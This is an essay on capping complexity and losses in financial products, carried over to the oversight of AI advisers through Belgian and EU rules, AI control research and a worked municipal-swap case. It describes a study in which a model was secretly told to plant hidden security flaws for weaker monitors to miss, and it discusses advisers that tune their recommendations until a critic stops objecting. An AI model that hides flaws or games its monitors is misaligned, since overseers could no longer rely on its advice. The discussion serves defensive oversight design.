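In 2010 Belgians held about €85 billion of structured products, which usually combine a savings component, such as a bond, with one or more derivatives. The IMF's *Belgium* (2013) puts this at nearly €8,000 per person, more than twice the figure for Italy. About 17,000 Belgians had reportedly lost some €300 million when Lehman Brothers collapsed. In June 2011 Belgium's regulator, the Financial Services and Markets Authority (FSMA), asked firms to stop selling "particularly complex" structured products to retail clients from 1 August. Firms could refuse, but most agreed in order to protect their reputations.

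Under the FSMA's *Moratorium on the Distribution of Particularly Complex Structured Products* (2011), a product counts as particularly complex if it fails any of four tests.

| Test | Example of a product that fails |
|---|---|
| The client can look up the price or rate that the product depends on | A product linked to a hedge fund |
| The strategy is not too complex to value | A product that passes on an index's losses but not an equal share of its gains |
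| The formula for the return uses at most three mechanisms | A product whose formula uses four |
| The seller is open about costs, credit risk and market value | A product whose value the seller does not publish at least quarterly |

A mechanism is a step in calculating the return, such as a multiplier or a cap on gains. The FSMA does not count steps that guarantee a minimum return or smooth out price swings by averaging, because they help the client.

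According to the FSMA's *Technical questions relating to the provisions of the moratorium* (2011), a product also fails the test of strategy if a tiny move in the underlying price can change a payment by more than 10 percent of the amount invested. The regulator's example is a five-year product that pays 5 percent a year, or only 1 percent if the underlying price has fallen. A tiny fall could cost the client 20 percent over the five years.

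These tests apply regardless of how risky the product is. GlobalCapital quoted Jean-Michel Van Cottem, an FSMA director, defending this choice: "if the product is over complex, how can you understand the risk". Firms may still sell complex products to a client who holds more than €500,000 with them, but only for the part above that amount.

### What a cap on mechanisms catches

Research on the wider European market helps explain what such a limit can achieve. *Catering to investors through product complexity* (Célérier and Vallée, 2016) uses a program to analyse the formulas of about 55,000 retail products issued between 2002 and 2010. The average formula had 2.5 features, such as a cap or a barrier, and complexity rose by more than 15 percent over the period. Products with more features tended to have higher headline rates (the annual return in the best case) and were more likely to expose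 clients to a total loss.

Banks also earned higher mark-ups on complex products and on those with high headline rates. Célérier and Vallée estimated the mark-ups on 141 products by comparing each price with what it would cost the bank to hedge its side of the contract. One French product, Jayanne 4, raised more than €2 billion with a formula that combined four share indices, a worst-performer rule and six-monthly averages. After eight years it had returned less than 2 percent a year.

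The published version, *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (2017), concludes that complexity is a by-product of banks catering to investors who want high returns. If so, a cap on mechanisms removes one way to offer an attractive headline rate, but a bank can still sell a bad product with a simple formula.

Fixeo, a three-year French product, shows why the other tests are needed alongside the Belgian cap on features. If the share index was at or above its starting level after 18 months, the product ended and paid a 12 percent gain. Otherwise, after three years, it paid a 24 percent gain if the index had recovered to its starting level, and returned the client's money if the index was down by no more than 40 percent. After a larger fall, the client bore the whole loss. Célérier and Vallée count three features, so Fixeo would pass the cap if the FSMA counted the same way. But it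 would fail the test of strategy, because the client could gain at most 24 percent but lose everything, and because a tiny move in the index around its starting level could change the final payment by 24 percent of the investment.

At least three-quarters of the products in the European sample had three features or fewer, so a cap of three would have stopped at most a quarter of them. In Belgium, the test of strategy probably stopped more products than the cap did. That test would also have stopped Procter & Gamble's swap, which used a one-line formula and two published yields but could cost the company many times what it could save.

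### What happened to the Belgian market

The IMF found that the moratorium had made retail products simpler and easier to compare. Reverse convertibles and several other risky types disappeared from ordinary retail sale, though firms still sold some to clients above the €500,000 threshold. The FSMA's 2013 review reported that the volume of new products had stayed roughly constant since the moratorium began, and that six in ten products used two mechanisms or fewer.

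Risk.net's *Q&A* with an FSMA adviser instead describes a dramatic fall in new products. The choice of starting date may explain part of the disagreement, because annual sales had already fallen from €18.6 billion in 2007 to €9.7 billion in 2010. Most of this evidence concerns the products on offer, so it does not show that clients earned more.

Banks kept finding new forms of complexity. A product with a simple formula can depend on an index that the bank has designed with a complicated one. In November 2011, less than four months after the moratorium began, the FSMA started counting the mechanisms inside such indices too. In 2014 it excluded structured products whose holders would rank behind other creditors, two features it had not seen combined when it wrote the tests.

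The FSMA rejected 16 of the 39 products with new features that it examined in 2018. In 2020 it rejected 12 of 38, often because of the banks' own indices, according to the trade publication SRP. In 2023 it rejected none. Specialists have had to decide what counts towards the cap of three, so the cap is harder to apply than it sounds. The FSMA could adapt the tests quickly because they were not law. It originally expected binding rules to replace them, but its website still presents the moratorium as a current request.

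Clients can also take their money elsewhere. Schaeken Willemaers (2014), in *Client protection under Belgian financial law*, cites a report that Belgians were moving money to trading platforms in Germany and Switzerland. She argues that bans should be a last resort, and would rather have advisers who understand their products and have no sales targets. That is a good alternative when advisers can understand what they recommend.

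### Limits on losses

Simple products can also do serious harm. In a contract for difference (CFD), a client bets on changes in the price of an asset, such as a currency, without owning it. The client deposits only a fraction of the amount at stake. According to the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2018), national studies found that 74 to 89 percent of retail accounts typically lost money on CFDs, with average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per client.

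In August 2018 ESMA began limiting the leverage that firms could offer retail clients. The limits ranged from 30 times the deposit for major currencies to twice the deposit for cryptocurrencies. At 30 times, a €1,000 deposit controls €30,000 of currency, and a 3.3 percent fall in the currency uses up the deposit. At 200 times, which some firms had offered, a 0.5 percent fall is enough. Firms must also close a client's positions when too little of the deposit remains, and cannot make clients pay more than they hold in the account. If the currency falls by 10 percent before the firm can close the €30,000 position, the client loses €1,000 instead of €3,000.

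These limits work even if the client understands nothing about currencies. But they do not make the bet a good one, and a client can lose another €1,000 the following week.

ESMA went further with binary options, which pay a fixed sum if, for example, a share is above a certain price at a certain time. It banned their sale to retail clients from July 2018. Suppose a €100 bet earns €80 if the client is right and loses the €100 if not. A client who is right half the time loses €10 per bet on average, and a limit on the stake would only slow these losses. The client would have to be right 56 percent of the time to break even.

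A binary option has a simpler formula than most structured products, so a cap on mechanisms would not have stopped it. Even ESMA's ban on binary options proved too broad, and ESMA exempted two low-risk types when it renewed the ban in October 2018 (DLA Piper, 2018). Belgium had already banned CFDs and binary options in 2016 (Mizrahi, 2016), so it evidently did not consider its complexity tests sufficient.

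### Simple rules beside complex models

Banks are sophisticated users of their own risk models, but their regulators have also turned to simple limits. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England argued for such limits in *The Dog and the Frisbee*, a 2012 speech written with Vasileios Madouros. A dog catches a frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant, without solving any equations. Haldane thought bank regulation had become too complicated to work as well as such a simple rule. The first Basel agreement on bank capital had 30 pages and the third had 616.

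He argued mainly that a model estimating thousands of quantities from a short history can fit the past closely and still predict badly. In a sample of about 100 large banks before the 2008 crisis, a plain ratio of capital to assets was better at identifying those that later failed than a ratio that weighted the assets for risk.

The Basel III agreement added two simple limits alongside the risk models. The leverage ratio requires capital of at least 3 percent of a bank's total exposure, regardless of the models' estimates. The output floor prevents banks that use their own models from calculating risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the regulators' standard weights would give.

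Suppose a bank has €1,000 billion of assets. Weighted for risk, they come to €200 billion under the bank's own models and €400 billion under the standard weights. A capital requirement of 6 percent of the bank's own figure would be €12 billion. The output floor raises the weighted figure to €290 billion and the requirement to €17.4 billion, but the leverage ratio requires €30 billion.

Banks can game simple rules too. The leverage ratio requires the same capital for a government bond as for a speculative loan, so a bank bound only by that ratio has a reason to choose the loan. Some banks have also shrunk their balance sheets just before reporting dates. Basel III therefore keeps the risk-weighted requirement as well, so that a bank with many risky loans must hold more capital. The simple limits still constrain a bank that understates its risks.

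An overseer can combine limits on AI advice in the same way. A lender could let an AI system recommend the size of each loan based on the system's own estimate of the risk, but require a person to approve any loan above €50,000. If the estimate were badly wrong, the fixed limit would still cap the loss on each loan, though losses could add up across 1,000 loans with the same error.

### Train the adviser to give answers others can check

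A developer can build a limit on complexity into an AI system by rewarding answers that a weaker system can check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a strong model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. They rewarded the prover in one role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in the other for wrong solutions that fooled it. They trained the verifier on both kinds of solution, and it became harder to fool.

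People with little time also became better at judging the honest prover's solutions, although nobody had trained the prover on their judgments. When the researchers rewarded only correctness, the solutions became harder for people to check. However, the legible model gained only about half as much accuracy as one trained for correctness alone.

Separating the two tasks might reduce this drawback. One model could look for the best answer with no restriction on its reasoning, and another could rewrite the solution in a form the verifier can check. Mathematicians already work this way when they find a proof first and formalise it in Lean later. The rewritten argument need not match the reasoning that produced the answer, as long as it establishes the answer by itself.

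That condition is harder to meet with ordinary advice. Suppose a system recommends selling a company's shares because of 400 weak signals, and a second system reduces these to three clear reasons. The overseer can check the three reasons, but they may not be strong enough to justify the sale. If the overseer approves it anyway, trusting the other 397 signals, the rewriting has not made the advice checkable. The prescribed graph that Zuckerman proposed for CDOs avoids this problem because a buyer who has checked the graph does not need to know why the seller chose it.

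### Adjust the limit to the results

An overseer may not know how strict to be. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method that adjusts the limit automatically. An AI agent suggests several actions and rates how useful each would be. One of them is a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers then rate every action, and the method chooses the action with the highest value of

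usefulness − λ × concern

Concern is the sum of the differences between each overseer's rating of the action and its rating of the fallback. The overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do. The number λ sets how much their concern counts, and it changes after every decision:

new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α)

Here harm is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it was not, α is the rate of harm the overseer will tolerate, and η sets how fast λ adjusts. With α at 5 percent and η at 0.3, each harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each safe one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe actions therefore offset one harmful one, which is how the method holds the long-run rate of harm at one in 20.

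Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software problems. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a minimal, a medium and a thorough solution. In about half the cases, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each solution, and each copy saw only four other files from the project.

| Rule for choosing a solution | Flawed solutions chosen | Problems solved |
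|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal one | 0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Calibrated, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough one | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but the reviewers contributed little. Picking the thorough solution at random for one problem in 11, and the minimal one otherwise, would also have led to flawed choices about 5 percent of the time and solved about 13.5 percent of the problems. The calibrated method solved only two or three more problems out of 300. It did better in a text-based adventure game, where a 15 percent target reduced ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 percent of steps without lowering the agent's score.

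The method also has to learn whether each action was harmful, which in finance can take years. Overman and Bayati prove that the harm rate after n decisions exceeds the target by at most

(L ÷ η + D + 1) ÷ n

where D is the delay before the result is known, counted in decisions, and L is how far λ must rise before the system always chooses the fallback. If an adviser makes one recommendation a week and each takes five years to judge, D is 260. After ten years, or 520 decisions, the guarantee still allows a harm rate more than 50 percentage points above the target.

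Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a limit on the long-run rate is a poor defence against rare catastrophes. An adviser that ruined one client in 100 would meet a 5 percent limit. The method therefore suits frequent, small decisions with quick results, such as routing customer complaints, and needs a separate cap on the largest loss. It also needs a safe fallback, and doing nothing is not safe for a client whose debts are growing.

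### Widen the adviser's freedom in stages

An overseer can also limit the harm an AI system can do and gradually give it more freedom. Suppose a state lets an AI system issue acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

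These numbers would be too small for a dangerous drug. By the 3/n rule, 100 patients without a serious error rule out only error rates above about 3 percent, and 500 rule out rates above about 0.6 percent. The short list makes the risk more acceptable because a wrong choice of cream will usually do less harm than a wrong choice of pill. If the state later wanted to add stronger drugs, the system's record with creams would be weak evidence that it could prescribe the stronger drugs safely.

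An overseer who uses this design should decide in advance which results would send the system back to an earlier stage. Otherwise the system can gain freedom just by treating enough patients. The count should also restart when the developer changes the model, because results from the first 400 patients are weak evidence about the new version.

### Does a limit give up what makes AI useful?

The main objection to all these limits is that the most valuable AI advice may be what people could not have worked out themselves. A rule that allows only advice people can understand would then exclude the best advice, and the loss would grow as AI systems improved.

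The Belgian moratorium is weak evidence on this point because the products it removed were probably not very valuable. Célérier and Vallée cite theoretical work by Thorsten Hens and Marc Oliver Rieger, who found that the most popular structured products give rational investors no additional benefit. An AI system's recommendations may be far more valuable than a bank's eight-year bond linked to four share indices.

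A limit that requires advice to be checkable, but not necessarily understandable, preserves much of that value. A rule that someone must first understand the whole argument would have blocked the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but a rule that Lean must accept the proof would have allowed it. Even the more lenient rule would have delayed more than half of the mathematical results that OpenAI released that month, because they had no complete certificate.

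When nobody can check an AI system's advice, the overseer can limit how much is staked on it. Suppose a pension fund with €1 billion lets an AI system invest 2 percent of it by a method nobody understands. The fund can lose at most €20 million if the system cannot borrow. If the method earns five percentage points a year more than the fund's other investments, the fund gains an extra €1 million a year, instead of the €50 million it could have gained by investing everything that way. The fund gives up a lot if the system is as good as it seems, but it also gets a record of the system's results that may justify a larger stake later. Regulators would still need to watch the total staked across all funds, because 500 funds that each follow the same system with 2 percent of their money could all lose it on the same day.

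Some decisions, such as whether to have an operation or merge with a rival company, cannot be divided in this way. If the decision is also irreversible and nobody can check the advice, the overseer must either give up the possible benefit or rely on the adviser's record in other cases. Refusing the advice is usually better while that record is short, because a client who waits can often take the advice later. Refusing is a much harder choice when a patient will die without treatment, and the overseer may then reasonably accept advice that would be too risky for someone who could wait.

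## A worked case: an AI system advises a town on its debt

In this invented case, a town has borrowed at a variable rate, and an AI system recommends a one-year contract to reduce its interest costs. The town saves $0.4 million if the advice is sound, but loses $10 million if it contains a serious flaw, such as a wrong assumption about how two interest rates move together. Nobody at the town can follow the system's reasoning.

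### The break-even chance

If p is the chance that the advice is flawed, the town gains on average from signing when

0.4 × (1 − p) > 10 × p

This is true when p is below 0.4 ÷ 10.4, or about 3.8 percent. The town's finance officer thinks about one such recommendation in ten is flawed. At that rate the town would lose $640,000 on average by signing, so it needs better evidence or better terms.

A clean track record could supply the evidence. By the exact version of the 3/n rule, the town would need 77 comparable recommendations without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3.8 percent. At one recommendation a year, that would take 77 years.

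### One critic, then two

The town asks a second AI system to look for flaws. Tests suggest that this critic catches 70 percent of flawed recommendations and wrongly objects to 10 percent of sound ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 100 are flawed and 900 are sound. The critic lets through 30 flawed ones and 810 sound ones. If it reports no problem, the chance of a flaw is therefore 30 ÷ 840, or about 3.6 percent.

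The town may sign, but only by a narrow margin. If the critic caught 60 percent of flawed recommendations, 40 of the 850 that got through would be flawed, or about 4.7 percent, and the town should refuse. The decision changes at a catch rate of about 68 percent, and few tests are precise enough to distinguish 68 percent from 65.

A second critic with the same catch rate helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first critic's. Only nine flawed recommendations then pass both critics, along with 729 sound ones, and the chance that an approved recommendation is flawed falls to about 1.2 percent. If the second critic has the same blind spots, all 30 flawed recommendations still pass, and the town learns nothing from the second review. If the second critic misses 60 percent of the flaws that the first one missed, the chance is about 2.4 percent.

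### Cap the loss instead

Now suppose the town can change the contract to cap its loss at $2 million. The break-even chance rises to 0.4 ÷ 2.4, or about 16.7 percent. The finance officer's estimate of 10 percent is below that, so the town can sign without first asking a critic.

The table shows the average result per recommendation if the town signs whenever no critic objects.

| | Possible loss of $10 million | Loss capped at $2 million |
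|---|---|---|
| No critic | −$640,000 | +$160,000 |
| One critic that catches 60% | −$76,000 | +$244,000 |
| One critic that catches 70% | +$24,000 | +$264,000 |
| Two independent critics at 70% each | +$201,600 | +$273,600 |

Limiting the loss can therefore help more than improving the checks. A single critic would have to catch about 84 percent of flaws to be worth as much as the cap. Two fully independent critics would do slightly better than the cap, but they are hard to find, and once the cap is in place, adding the second critic is worth less than $10,000.

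However, the table leaves out the price of the cap, and whoever bears the other $8 million will charge for it. The town should pay at most $160,000, since above that price it would do better to refuse the contract. A dealer who agreed that the chance of a flaw was 10 percent would want at least $800,000, twice what the town hopes to save.

The price of the cap is therefore evidence of how likely the large loss is. If a dealer offers the cap for $50,000, the dealer presumably puts the chance of that loss below 1 percent, and will have to pay if that is wrong. The quote should come from a dealer who is not selling the original contract, because the seller could underprice the cap and recover the difference through the contract's other terms.

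### Where would the 10 percent come from?

The finance officer could start by looking at how similar contracts have turned out. American municipalities have paid at least $9 billion to cancel swaps since the 2008 financial crisis, according to Bloomberg data reported by the NZ Herald. That total is a reason for caution, but it isn't a failure rate, because it doesn't show how many swaps turned out well. A town that pays to cancel a swap may also have been right to sign it.

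It would be better to have specialists examine the system's past recommendations to similar towns. If they found serious flaws in five out of 50, the estimated starting chance would be 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 22 percent. With one critic and no cap, the town should sign only if the starting chance is below 10.7 percent. That threshold is inside the interval, so the study would not settle the question. With one critic and the cap, the town could sign at any starting chance up to 37.5 percent, which is above the whole interval. The cap therefore also makes the decision much less sensitive to the starting chance, which nobody knows well.

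### Where would the 70 percent come from?

Researchers measure a catch rate by planting errors and counting how many the critic finds. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific papers and gave the papers to 12 AI reviewers. On astrophysics papers, the best system found 70.6 percent of the errors, and single models found between 12 and 61 percent. On machine learning papers, the best system found 81 percent. Most systems found blatant errors more often than subtle ones, so the town needs to know the catch rate for the kind of flaw that would cost it $10 million.

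Other tests give very different figures. In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026), a critic caught 87 percent of the genuine issues in insurance cases. In *EduPanel* (2026), human experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 percent of planted errors and disputed 10 percent of correct ratings. A critic that matched those experts would leave the town with a 6.5 percent chance of a flaw.

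False alarms need as much care as the catch rate. Zubeldia and colleagues report false-positive rates below 10 percent for most systems, but these are shares of the objections raised, not of the sound papers. Suppose a critic makes eight objections to a typical sound contract, each with a 5 percent chance of being mistaken. About a third of sound contracts would then receive at least one mistaken objection. If the town refuses all of these, fewer sound contracts get through, and the chance that a contract that gets through is flawed rises from about 3.6 percent to 4.8 percent. The critic would fail the town's test even though its false-positive rate looks lower.

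The town can help the critic catch more errors by giving it the contract's figures and software to recalculate them. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) warns that AI systems' mistakes in financial reasoning often escape notice because the text is coherent even when the numbers are wrong. In the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, a Claude model found 91 percent of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers when it could run code, and 79 percent when it had no tools.

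Making two critics independent is harder. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 percent of the errors. Replacing one review with a review by another company's model raised the share to 56.7 percent. But two reviews by the other company's strongest model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from the second reviewer being better rather than different.

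Critics bought from two different companies may still miss the same flaws. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. The town should therefore plant flaws in old recommendations and count how many both critics miss, instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

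### An adviser that anticipates the critic

A catch rate measured on planted errors applies only if the real flaws in the adviser's recommendations resemble the planted ones. They may not if the adviser can test its recommendations on the critic first, as banks could test their deals on the rating agencies' software. Suppose the AI system revises each recommendation until the critic has no objection. Some revisions will correct the flaw, but others will only move it to a place the critic doesn't check. Suppose one recommendation in ten is still flawed, and the critic catches 20 percent of those flaws. The critic will report fewer problems than before, but a clean report will lower the chance of a flaw only from 10 percent to 9 percent.

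The adviser can get flawed arguments past the critic without intending to. If its developer trained it with a similar critic, it has already learned which arguments pass. The town can let the adviser use one critic to improve its drafts and keep another, which the adviser has never had access to, for the final decision. The town can also measure how often the second critic catches flaws that an AI system has deliberately written to escape notice. This rate would be lower than the rate for ordinary planted errors, and safer to rely on.

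### When nobody can cap the loss

If no dealer will sell a cap at a reasonable price, the town might consider signing for a tenth of the amount. The saving would then be $40,000 and the possible loss $1 million, so the break-even chance would still be 3.8 percent. A smaller contract protects the town from ruin but doesn't make a bad bet worth taking. A cap can do that because it reduces the loss by a larger proportion than the saving.

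The $10 million is also an estimate, probably from the adviser. If the true figure is $50 million, the break-even chance is about 0.8 percent, and even two independent critics would not be enough. A town needs an estimate of its possible loss to calculate a break-even chance.

Averages also understate the harm of a very large loss. If a town would have to cut essential services to cover a $10 million loss, that loss is more than 25 times as bad as losing $0.4 million. A town with little in reserve should therefore accept the advice only if the chance of a flaw is well below 3.8 percent. Refusing costs it at most the $0.4 million it would have saved.

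### Jefferson County, Alabama

Jefferson County took similar advice on a far larger scale. In 1996 it agreed in court to repair its sewers, which had been leaking into local rivers, and the work cost much more than it expected. *Southern Discomfort* (2010), a law review article on the crisis that followed, describes how the JPMorgan banker Charles LeCroy urged the county to replace its fixed-rate debt with variable-rate debt and protect itself with swaps. By 2008 the county had $3.2 billion of sewer debt and had signed 18 swaps with a notional amount of more than $5 billion.

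Nobody on the county's side could check the advice. Its bond lawyer, Bill Slaughter, said that neither he nor anyone on the county commission really understood how the market priced swaps. Three swaps signed in October 2002 were worth minus $22 million to the county on the first day.

Under those swaps, the county paid a fixed 3.92 percent and received about two-thirds of LIBOR, which was supposed to cover the variable interest on its bonds. If LIBOR is 3 percent and the bonds' interest rate is 2 percent, the bank's payment covers the bond interest and the county pays 3.92 percent in all. But regular auctions set the rate on many of the bonds. If an auction fails and the bonds' rate rises to 8 percent while LIBOR falls to 1.5 percent, the bank pays 1 percent and the county's total cost is 10.92 percent.

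Something like this happened in 2008. The bond insurers had invested in subprime mortgages, the rating agencies downgraded the insurers, and the auctions failed. The rate on some bonds rose as high as 10 percent. The county's own downgrade then allowed the swaps to be terminated. By December, terminating them would have cost $735 million, more than the county's annual budget. The county went bankrupt in 2011.

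### Which step would have stopped it?

The county had its own advisers, but they were poorly placed to object. The SEC's *Complaint* (2009) against LeCroy and a colleague shows that JPMorgan paid the county's swap, legal and financial advisers through the swaps, at the county's direction. The three received $465,000 for one $1.1 billion swap.

Competing bids would have revealed the excessive price. The county paid fees of 19 to 20 basis points, or about 0.2 percent, while JPMorgan charged 6 basis points on a New York swap that it won by competitive bidding. The SEC alleged that the bank avoided competition by paying rivals, including $3 million to Goldman Sachs, and that it paid millions more to firms connected to friends of the commissioners. The bank recovered these payments through the price of the swaps. At one signing, a colleague asked LeCroy on a recorded line whether there were any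 other fees, and he said no. About two hours later, he told her that $2.6 million would go to a firm run by a friend of the commission's president.

JPMorgan's securities firm settled without admitting or denying the allegations. According to the SEC (2009), the firm paid a $25 million penalty and $50 million to the county, and gave up $647 million in termination fees it claimed the county owed.

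A limit on losses would have helped the county most. A fair price would not have saved it, because a swap at 6 basis points would still have failed to cover the bonds when the auctions collapsed. The county's sewer revenue was only just enough to pay its debts at the low rates of the time, which left nothing for higher costs. An overseer could have seen the danger just by asking how much the county might have to pay if the bonds and the swaps stopped matching, or if it had to leave the swaps early, and where the money would come from. A limit on losses does not depend on predicting their cause, so it would have been useful even if, as the municipal adviser Peter Shapiro said, nobody would have anticipated the events of 2008.

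Someone outside the commission would have had to enforce the limit, since a jury later convicted its president, Larry Langford, of bribery. Orange County, California, which went bankrupt in 1994, had the same weakness even without bribery. The county's auditor called for more oversight of the treasurer's investments in 1987 and again in 1991, according to AJR. By the collapse, the treasurer had leveraged the portfolio more than 2.7 times, according to the California State Auditor. The town's calculation assumes that an objection stops the deal, but the auditor's calls for oversight didn't stop the treasurer.

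Alabama has since tightened its rules. The Alabama Code's *Public Bidding of Swap Agreements* (2010) requires Jefferson County to invite at least four providers to bid for every swap. Counties must also file the Alabama Department of Examiners of Public Accounts' *County Government Bond Financing Review Form* (2021), on which they confirm that they have received information on risks, including early termination, and that an adviser has reviewed the documents. But that adviser can be the county's own lawyer or administrator, who may understand swaps no better than Slaughter did. The county can also file the form up to ten business days after the deal. The form would be more useful if the county had to file it before signing and state the most it could have to pay to leave the swap and how much it has set aside to do so.
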